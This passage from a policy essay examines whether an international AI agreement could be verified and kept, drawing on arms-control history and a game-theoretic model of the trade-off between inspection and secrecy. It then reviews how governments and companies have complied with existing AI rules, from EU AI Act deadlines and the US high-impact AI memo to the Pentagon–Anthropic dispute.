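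Law-abiding democracies can also abandon arms control treaties. The five countries that left the landmine treaty gave the required six months' notice and broke no rule. They left because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had convinced them that they might need mines. Ukraine couldn't lawfully withdraw in the middle of a war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. An AI agreement that was as easy to leave would be weakest in a crisis, when its members most needed it.

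New START ended more gradually. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits on warheads. Inspections and data exchanges had stopped, which made this promise harder to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no binding limits on their nuclear forces.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded that week, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. When the six months were up, a source told the newspaper there was no dialogue at all. In November, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin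 and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but that aim doesn't limit any country's weapons.

### What the rules that held had in common

From 2011 until at least 2019, Russia complied with New START while breaking the INF Treaty. Its leaders and its bad relations with Washington were the same in both cases, so neither its form of government nor its hostility can explain why it kept one treaty and broke the other.

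Russia had more to gain from cheating on the INF Treaty than on New START, and was less likely to be caught early. The INF Treaty barred Russia and the United States from having a type of missile that China and other countries near Russia were free to build, and by 2004 Russia was openly saying that it wanted to end or change the treaty. New START restricted the American weapons that could destroy Russia. It also allowed 18 inspections a year, whereas inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001. With only two treaties to compare, it isn't possible to tell whether Russia's incentives or the inspections mattered more.

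Ford argues that Moscow's compliance rises and falls with the state of relations. The 1980s and 1990s fit this quite well, but Russia's record under New START doesn't, and the treaty's history doesn't fit Gray's paradox well either. Relations were poor for most of the treaty's life, yet both sides kept to limits on their most important weapons for years. They had, however, agreed on those limits when relations were friendlier, and they failed to replace them once relations had turned hostile.

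The record also weakens Dodge's claim that compliance depends mainly on the form of government. Koch and colleagues, whose study came from the same think tank, describe how democratic Germany secretly broke the disarmament terms of the Versailles Treaty in the 1920s. Russia's strategic cuts are an imperfect example of an undemocratic state complying, since many of the missiles it gave up were wearing out anyway.

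Germany's politicians had never accepted Versailles as legitimate, and Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements that others force on them. Syria, which joined the chemical weapons treaty under threat of attack, fits this pattern. The pattern is a problem for plans that use the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting AI inspections, because a state that signs to avoid an attack has a strong motive to hide what it can.

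Several of the treaties that lasted also left room for error. American negotiators wanted to detect any violation large enough to matter in a war, early enough to respond, but didn't try to catch every breach. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few dozen hidden ones would have changed very little, so each government could wait, complain and negotiate without putting its survival at risk.

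An AI treaty could create a similar margin by setting its limits far below the level experts consider dangerous, so that a cheater would have to exceed them many times over to gain a decisive advantage. The nuclear margin lasted for decades because warheads didn't become much easier to build in secret, whereas better algorithms would shrink an AI margin every year.

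## Whether cheating on AI rules could be caught without exposing secrets

The record of older treaties suggests that an AI agreement would need inspectors. But a rival's inspectors may also discover weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency–security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

Coe and Vaynman point out that two rivals that both stop arming can keep the same balance of power and save a great deal of money, so both should want a deal. The usual explanation for why rivals often don't make one is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could open its factories and bases until the other side was satisfied. They try to explain why states refuse to do that.

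### Two conditions for a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states divide something worth 1 per round. State B might arm, and state A monitors it. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms race. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept. If B accepts, it can still secretly invest in weapons.

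B keeps the deal only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ[*W* − *V*].

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next round, like *w* in the earlier calculations.
- λ is the chance that B's secret effort succeeds within one round.
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- *k* is what the effort costs B.
- *W* is what the rest of the game is worth to B once it has the new weapons.
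- *V* is what the rest of the game is worth to B if A catches and punishes it.
- *S* is the surplus, or how much more the two states get in total from the deal than from its collapse.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what B risks. A can use the surplus to reward B for complying, and B loses that reward if its effort succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and A notices.

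Sometimes A's own spies and satellites detect enough. If they don't, B has to open up to monitors, and the deal must then meet a second condition:

1 + δ*M* − *k* + δ[λ*W* + (1 − λ)*U*] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

Here *M* is what A would get by starting a conflict while B was open to monitoring, and *U* is what B gets without a deal. The 1 on the left is the value of the current round, which the two states have already divided. The right-hand side is the value of the whole game if nobody wastes anything on weapons or conflict.

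State A can abandon the deal by using what its monitors have learned to attack, and state B can abandon it by expelling the monitors and arming. The deal has to give each state at least as much as it would get by abandoning it. If monitoring raises *M* too far, no deal can satisfy both.

### A worked example

Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole game is worth 10. Let *k* be 0.1 and *W* be 8. Suppose that without a deal A would act against B at once, which would leave A with 5 and B with 3. *V* and *U* are then both 3, and *S* is 2. If λ is 0.3, the first condition becomes

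1.8 × (0.3 + 0.7τ) ≥ 1.25,

so A needs at least a 56% chance of detecting the effort. The second condition becomes 4.95 + 0.9*M* ≤ 10, so *M* can be at most 5.61.

| Chance that cheating succeeds in a round (λ) | Detection chance needed (τ) | Highest value of conflict to the monitor (*M*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 6.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 5.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 5.11 |

As cheating gets faster, monitors have to detect more of it while learning less about everything else. Above a λ of about 0.42, the deal fails even if cheating is certain to be detected.

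The middle column applies when monitoring gives A no advantage in a conflict. If monitoring instead raises A's value from conflict to 5.5 and lowers B's to 2.5 when λ is 0.3, A must get at least 5.5 from the deal. That leaves less to reward B, so the required chance of detection rises from 56% to 67%.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if monitoring exposes nothing except cheating, a deal is always possible, however much a state could gain by breaking it. This is because a state that sees the cheating at once is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. Their conclusion partly answers sceptics who think the prospect of a decisive lead would defeat any agreement.

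The answer assumes that each round is too short for much arming. For AI, a round would be the time A needs to notice a secret project and respond. Suppose such a project has a 5% chance each month of producing a decisive system. With the other numbers unchanged, its cumulative chance of success passes 42% in the eleventh month, so A has about ten months to notice and respond. At 20% a month, A has only two.

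The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make a deal harder to sustain by exposing honest states to punishment. Both states in the model know every value in the formulas, but nobody knows these values for AI. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and let each inspect the other, and find that a deal is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

### Limits that needed no inspectors

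The naval powers agreed to limit large warships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage but expected them to discover large ones.

The same governments failed to limit their armies and air forces. A factory could switch from making airliners to making bombers, so inspectors would have had to look inside civilian industry. Allied inspectors had done this in Germany after the First World War, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought it worked. But Britain refused inspections at home. Its stocks of war material were so low that it was relying on nobody finding out, and the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If French inspectors had seen the shortage, France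 might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A state may therefore refuse inspections to hide its weakness, even when it has no forbidden weapons.

The superpowers had a similar experience with nuclear missiles. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they didn't want such inspections on their own territory either. By 1972 satellites could count missile launchers from space, and the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on satellites alone for verification. The treaty limited silos and submarines because satellites could detect those more reliably than the missiles themselves.

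Better satellites may not be the whole explanation, because the 1964 freeze would also have locked in an American lead. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. Later the missiles went into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. This is encouraging for AI, because governments can choose to make their military systems look different from civilian ones.

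### When inspections were necessary

Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that guarded him. That service had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

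American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the United States wouldn't have invaded in 2003. There is good evidence that Iraq would have accepted inspections, but it is less certain that this would have prevented the invasion, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might not have been satisfied with proof that he had disarmed.

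The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between catching cheating and protecting secrets. Satellites couldn't reliably track the missiles it banned, which were small and carried on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. One Soviet plant made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which looked much alike, and inspectors who examined every missile to tell them apart would have learned a lot about the SS-25. American engineers devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Russia later broke the treaty, but only after the inspections had ended.

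New leaders in Moscow also helped, because they concluded that the Soviet military had resisted inspections mostly to hide its own waste and incompetence. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can make arms control possible by making rivals less certain about each other. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The United States and China look more like states that expect to be deceived, so a change of leader in either country could be an opportunity for intensively verified agreements as well as the danger sceptics describe.

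Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and each could have other explanations. But the internal documents support their argument more strongly than the outcomes alone would. In 1951, for example, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union fewer places to hide weapons but expose more American secrets.

### The dead zone for arms control

Vaynman and Volpe point out that almost all technologies, including many that states have managed to limit, are dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. They argue that two other properties matter more. One is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors of a widely used technology see more secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

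| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: intrusive but tolerable inspections | Cyber weapons and drones: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies in this way, splitting some into periods as the technology changed. Five fell into the dead zone. The only agreement they found covering any of those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

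Talks on anti-satellite weapons show why arms control is so difficult in the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban these weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the Space Shuttle as one, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help but would reveal too much about other American systems. Bad relations may also have contributed to the failure, but the two countries still signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the first round of satellite talks was stalling.

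Nuclear technology is also hard to interpret, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States still let inspectors into their nuclear plants, and Vaynman and Volpe think this is because inspectors can learn little from a reactor about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and make an attack on Germany less likely.

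Vaynman and Volpe place AI firmly in the dead zone. The same model may be used to plan deliveries or military operations, and an inspector may have to examine its inner workings to find out which. They repeat the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), calling proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency "fundamentally flawed".

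Coe and Vaynman's argument is most convincing for rules that apply only to military AI. A limit on every large training run, like the one in the MIRI draft, is different because inspectors don't need to know what the model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option that the great powers didn't take between the wars, banning all motor vehicles. Inspectors wouldn't have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but civilians would have lost theirs too. A general limit on training likewise makes cheating easier to recognise but gives up whatever good larger civilian models would do. It also doesn't solve the second problem, that inspectors may see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

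### What inspectors would see in a data centre

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement wouldn't limit what either side built, so it would require less than the MIRI draft does.

Daley thinks AI data centres fall between missile silos and biology laboratories. They are fairly easy to find, but the same cluster of chips may serve a shopping website and an intelligence agency on the same day. Inspectors checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work. They might even learn how a leading company trains its models.

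In the model, this information raises *M* by an amount that depends on what A could do with it. Plans that rely on the threat of sabotage make the problem worse, because a list of power lines and cooling systems is also a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases would have helped the United States choose what to bomb.

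The two sides would also risk different secrets. In 1951, the CIA expected that Soviet inspectors would learn a great deal from American atomic research, while American inspectors would learn more about everything else because the Soviet Union was so closed. Similarly, under an AI agreement, the United States might worry about exposing its companies' training methods, and China about what inspectors would see on the way to the data centre.

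Admitting inspectors harms a state only if they learn things its rival couldn't have found out anyway. If spies can already steal most of the laboratories' secrets, as supporters of whole-lab inspections claim, inspections would raise *M* very little. Better security at AI companies would leave more secrets for inspectors to expose, so inspections would do more harm.

The trade-off is probably harshest for undeclared sites. Looking for a hidden data centre could mean entering a military base at short notice, and the United States has objected to this before. During chemical weapons talks in 1984, the Pentagon supported unimpeded access to military sites, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union could then enter sensitive American buildings simply by making a complaint. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons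 programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States also opposed stronger monitoring of biological weapons in 1991, mainly to protect its own biodefence work, although it had recently learned how large the Soviet programme was.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about how the inspections would work, among other things, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

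Daley points out that no scientist had calculated either number. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Science couldn't settle how many visits were enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, five of them are illegal tests, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits then have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 31% chance. If a round of the model lasts a year, 31% is just enough when λ is 0.2 but far too little when λ is 0.3. Whether seven visits are enough therefore depends on how quickly the other side could gain from cheating, which seismographs can't measure.

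Daley expects the same argument about AI, complicated further by AI tools. These tools can find a forbidden training run in records that would have been useless to earlier inspectors. But they can also infer other things from those records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. A state also has to worry about what its rival's future systems will find in records it hands over today.

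Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads the inspected state to release less information, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The worked example shows how more powerful checks could prevent a deal. Suppose λ is 0.3 and B loses whatever A gains in a conflict. One set of checks detects 65% of cheating and raises *M* to 5.3. At that level, a deal requires a 63% chance of detection, so these checks are enough. A more powerful set detects 90% but raises *M* to 5.8, above the limit of 5.61, so the deal fails.

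But better monitoring doesn't always have this effect. The satellites that made SALT I possible could photograph Soviet silos with or without a treaty, so signing one exposed nothing new. Daley's loop applies to information a state has to hand over, such as chip logs, and much less to what a rival can see from orbit. Daley also doesn't estimate how strong the loop is.

### Checks designed to reveal less

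Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they hold that governments can constrain advanced AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Several of the technical proposals described earlier, such as digital fingerprints and sealed test rooms, are meant to do for data centres what the INF sensor did for missiles.

Zero-knowledge proofs let one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, an operator could prove that a training run stayed below a limit without disclosing the model or its data. Daley accepts that a well-designed proof limits what the proof itself reveals, but says that it doesn't settle who judges ambiguous evidence or how much remaining risk a government should accept. A proof about one run also doesn't rule out another run elsewhere.

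Daley requires "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting them to ignore what they weren't supposed to see. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, according to Daley, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

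A neutral monitor could also help if it had full access but told the other side only whether the monitored state was complying. *AI needs trust* (2026), published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia provide verification for AI. But China might not regard a close American ally as neutral. Even an international body can be infiltrated, as the UN inspectors in Iraq were.

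In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose controlling weapons that use AI rather than AI itself. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" that requires military AI to carry digital marks or run on separate hardware, so that outsiders can recognise it. The companies would join to keep their access to government customers. A cheater could leave off the mark, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that regular audits would make this costly. They admit that the plan works only if a secret lead would be short and small. It may therefore suit drones and missiles, but it doesn't help much with superintelligence, where people fear a large, lasting lead.

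### A trial that could settle the question

Both sides of this dispute make claims that engineers could test. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, but they still recommend starting the technical work before an agreement looks likely. They propose an exchange between verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, are a good precedent. International experts also spent two decades testing ways to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests before states adopted one. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI but thinks they would have to be much faster.

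The pilots described earlier include a team that tries to fool the checks. To measure the trade-off, a trial would also need a team that tries to learn too much. It could work like this:

1. American and Chinese engineers choose a data centre with thousands of chips and no real secrets. They give it invented ones, such as an unusual model design, a weak point in the power supply and a set of jobs for a fictional army.
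2. Operators run permitted work there for several months and hide forbidden training runs in some weeks, chosen at random.
3. Inspectors use the proposed checks to identify those weeks. Their mistakes about the other weeks show how common false alarms would be.
4. One group of spies receives everything that the inspectors receive, together with satellite images and public records, and tries to discover the invented secrets.
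5. A second group of spies tries to do the same with only the satellite images and public records.

The difference between the two groups would show what the inspections revealed. The trial would have to be fairly large. If inspectors caught all of 29 hidden runs, we could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of runs like these. If they caught six out of six, we could be 95% confident only that they catch at least about 61%.

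If the inspectors caught nearly every run and the first group of spies did hardly better than the second, Vaynman and Volpe would be wrong about declared data centres, although hidden ones would remain a problem. If every set of checks that caught most of the runs also revealed most of the secrets, the hope for privacy-preserving checks would be misplaced, at least with current methods. Governments would still have to judge how much each secret would be worth in a war.

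The organisers should also keep the records and give them to new spies every year, along with the best AI systems available at the time. That would test whether, as Daley worries, data that seem harmless today could reveal much more later.

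## Whether governments and companies follow the AI rules they already have

Nobody has tried a binding AI treaty yet, but governments and companies already have other AI rules to follow. Most of these rules require only paperwork, a designated official or a published policy, which is far less demanding than giving up a lead in AI. Responses to them still show how quickly governments keep their promises, and what governments and companies do when a rule gets in their way.

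### European states and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI products already on sale and can fine companies. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test some high-risk products, such as certain biometric systems, before they go on sale.

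Most EU governments missed the deadline for designating both kinds of authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after it, nine states had designated both, according to a running count by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Another twelve had done part of the work, such as drafting a law, and six had designated neither.

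Other counts differ, partly because official lists lag behind national laws. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight national contact points, and the national decisions behind three of them still needed final approval. That list omitted four of the nine states that the Future of Life Institute counted as complete. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) mapped 72 authorities across 30 countries in September 2026 but doesn't show how many states have finished.

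Even a state counted as "complete" may lack a supervisor for some of the rules. In August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor (*EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, 2026). A Danish law had named three authorities a year earlier, but it may not cover the new transparency rules for chatbots, which the article was about.

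States did better on a simpler duty. By June 2026, all 27 had identified the authorities that protect fundamental rights, though the deadline was November 2024. They could mostly list existing bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection agencies, whereas many governments needed a new law to supervise AI products. Germany's cabinet didn't adopt its draft until February 2026, and parliament still hadn't passed it in June. The delay in setting up supervision looks more like the failure through incapacity that Chayes and Chayes describe than like defiance.

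Meeting the deadline is also weak evidence that a country will follow the rest of the AI Act. Hungary, which has fought the EU for years over the rule of law, had designated both authorities while Germany, France and Sweden were still working on theirs. But Hungary made a government minister its market surveillance authority, and the Act requires these authorities to be independent and impartial. A minister may find it hard to be impartial about a company that the government wants to help.

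The Commission, which can bring legal proceedings against states that miss deadlines, missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 to publish guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. Andrews reported in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that two standards bodies had also missed their deadline for the technical standards companies need. The Commission then missed a second date for the guidance, according to CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance*. It released a draft in May, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

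| Duty | Who had to do it | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify authorities that protect fundamental rights | Member states | 2 November 2024 | All 27 had done so by June 2026 |
| Designate the two AI authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | 9 of 27 had done so by June 2026 |
| Write technical standards | Two standards bodies | Autumn 2025 | They now aim for the end of 2026 |
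| Explain which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |

Companies were supposed to follow the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. These rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, policing and border control. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission agreed in principle on 7 May to postpone them as part of a wider deal. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says the deadline is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

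Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, said that the EU needed more time because the standards weren't ready. That is a reasonable excuse, since companies can't easily follow a rule that nobody has explained. But some European lawmakers questioned how far large technology companies had influenced the proposal, which also came after months of pressure from the US government. Andrews notes that the Commission had promised the previous summer to keep to the timetable. Unfinished standards and outside pressure could both explain why the EU changed the rule before anyone had to comply with it.

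The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, matter most for transformative AI, and they started on time. Only the European Commission enforces them (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information 22 days later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

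It is less clear that the Commission has enough staff for the job. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The MIRI team estimated that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, or roughly 140 for each evaluator.

### American agencies and high-impact AI

US federal agencies faced a deadline with a stricter penalty, because they were supposed to stop using any "high-impact" AI that missed it. Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, set this rule in a memo to agencies on 3 April 2025 (Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

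Agencies had 365 days to document safeguards for each high-impact use of AI, including testing the system before use, assessing its likely effects, monitoring it for harm, training the people who operate it and giving the public a way to appeal. If a use did not meet these requirements, the agency had to safely discontinue it.

After the deadline, a news site that covers government technology asked 28 agencies what they had done (FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). It described 15 of them by name:

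| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs |
| Had safeguards, but their own records showed gaps | NASA, State |
| Reclassified some AI as not high-impact | Energy, Environmental Protection Agency |
| Identified no high-impact AI | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
| Published a list that didn't sort AI by risk | General Services Administration |
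| Published no update and didn't reply | Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation |

The article doesn't give results for the other 13, so nobody can calculate an overall rate of compliance from it.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, reported on its safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, including AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It retired four others or returned them to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor also said it had paused or discontinued any use that didn't meet the requirements. If the deadline caused these withdrawals, the rule changed the agencies' use of AI as well as their paperwork.

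The clearest breach was at the Environmental Protection Agency, which was still using one high-impact system that hadn't met all the requirements. The memo forbids this unless the agency has a waiver. The agency said it was still checking its systems, so the cause was probably delay rather than a decision to ignore the rule. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review hadn't been finished.

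Reclassification is harder to judge because each agency classifies its own systems, and outsiders can't tell an honest correction from an evasion. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. That may well be correct, because an office assistant that helps draft documents is rarely the main basis for a decision about somebody's rights. The budget office can ask to see an agency's reasons if the system belongs to a category that the memo presumes to be high-impact.

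The five silent agencies may have complied without announcing it, since by the deadline they had to document their safeguards and be ready to report them to the budget office, but not to publish them. Homeland Security had also been partly shut down for more than 50 days in a budget dispute. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year. The Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had had about two years to prepare.

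Failure to report AI safeguards matters more at some agencies than at others. Homeland Security uses an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by matching photographs against a database, so a missing safeguard could lead officers to detain the wrong person. It matters less at the Labor Department, whose only high-impact system removes personal details from documents.

The memo also gives agencies legal ways to avoid the safeguards. It exempts small, temporary pilot programmes, and it lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". FedScoop found hardly any waivers in use, and its one example was a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Officials who thought they were in a race with China could easily conclude that a slow safety review was an unacceptable impediment.

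### What the national security exemptions leave out

Both sets of rules largely leave out the military and intelligence uses of AI that critics worry about most. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company builds them. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and an army, the Act covers the hospitals' use but not the army's.

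The American exemptions take several forms:

- Vought's memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system.
- Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the safeguards for high-impact AI, though the memo encourages them to.
- Neither they nor the Pentagon have to publish a list of their AI systems.
- The memo's definition of an agency leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors run, including those that do national defence research.

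The last of these could matter a great deal for transformative AI. A government building its own advanced system might well put the project in a national laboratory, where it already has secure buildings, supercomputers and staff with security clearances. The memo's safety requirements would not apply to such a project.

There are good reasons for some of these exemptions. A public list of military AI systems would help an enemy, and EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Some rules still apply to exempt systems. The memo refers to the Pentagon's own policies, including a directive on autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon writes these policies itself, can change them, and judges in secret whether it has complied.

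An exemption like this would make an international agreement almost pointless. If the United States and China each promised to limit large training runs except for national security, either could classify its most important run as a defence project, leaving inspectors to verify only the less important ones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Where the law exempts the military, a supplier's contract may be one of the few outside limits on how the military uses AI. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred the Pentagon from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

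In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers that an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage American systems.

The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces operate, and that a commander couldn't depend on a company that might object in the middle of an operation. It said it had no plans to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic had forbidden. Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons alone. It also argued that the law permits some surveillance that only AI would make practical, such as combining commercial data that agencies can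 buy on millions of people.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that officials had probably punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which the US Constitution forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Its judges thought that interfering with military purchasing during a war would do more harm than letting one company lose money. Both decisions were preliminary and did not settle whether the government had acted legally.

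If the San Francisco judge was right, senior officials deliberately and openly broke a basic rule. Lateness or a lack of staff can't explain this dispute. A court intervened within a month, which gives some support to Dodge's view that the separation of powers restrains American governments. But Anthropic knew what the government had done and could sue, whereas nobody outside a secret training project would know there was anything to challenge.

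The Pentagon could also lawfully get around Anthropic's limits by buying from another company, so one supplier's limits do little if a competitor will accept looser terms. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the company accepted the principle that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes.

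### What companies promised the White House

Governments would depend on companies to carry out most AI rules, because companies train nearly all the leading models. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities and research risks to society. Apple joined in 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments down into 30 indicators and searched the 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. A company got 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13% (four).

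Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. The three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The average score was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero, out of 16 companies.

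These figures measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company would score 0 for excellent security it never wrote about, and could score 1 for a good policy it published and ignored. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving public evidence, and that secrecy about security can be sensible. They think companies could still disclose more without harming themselves, for example by confirming that they have an insider threat programme but not explaining how it works.

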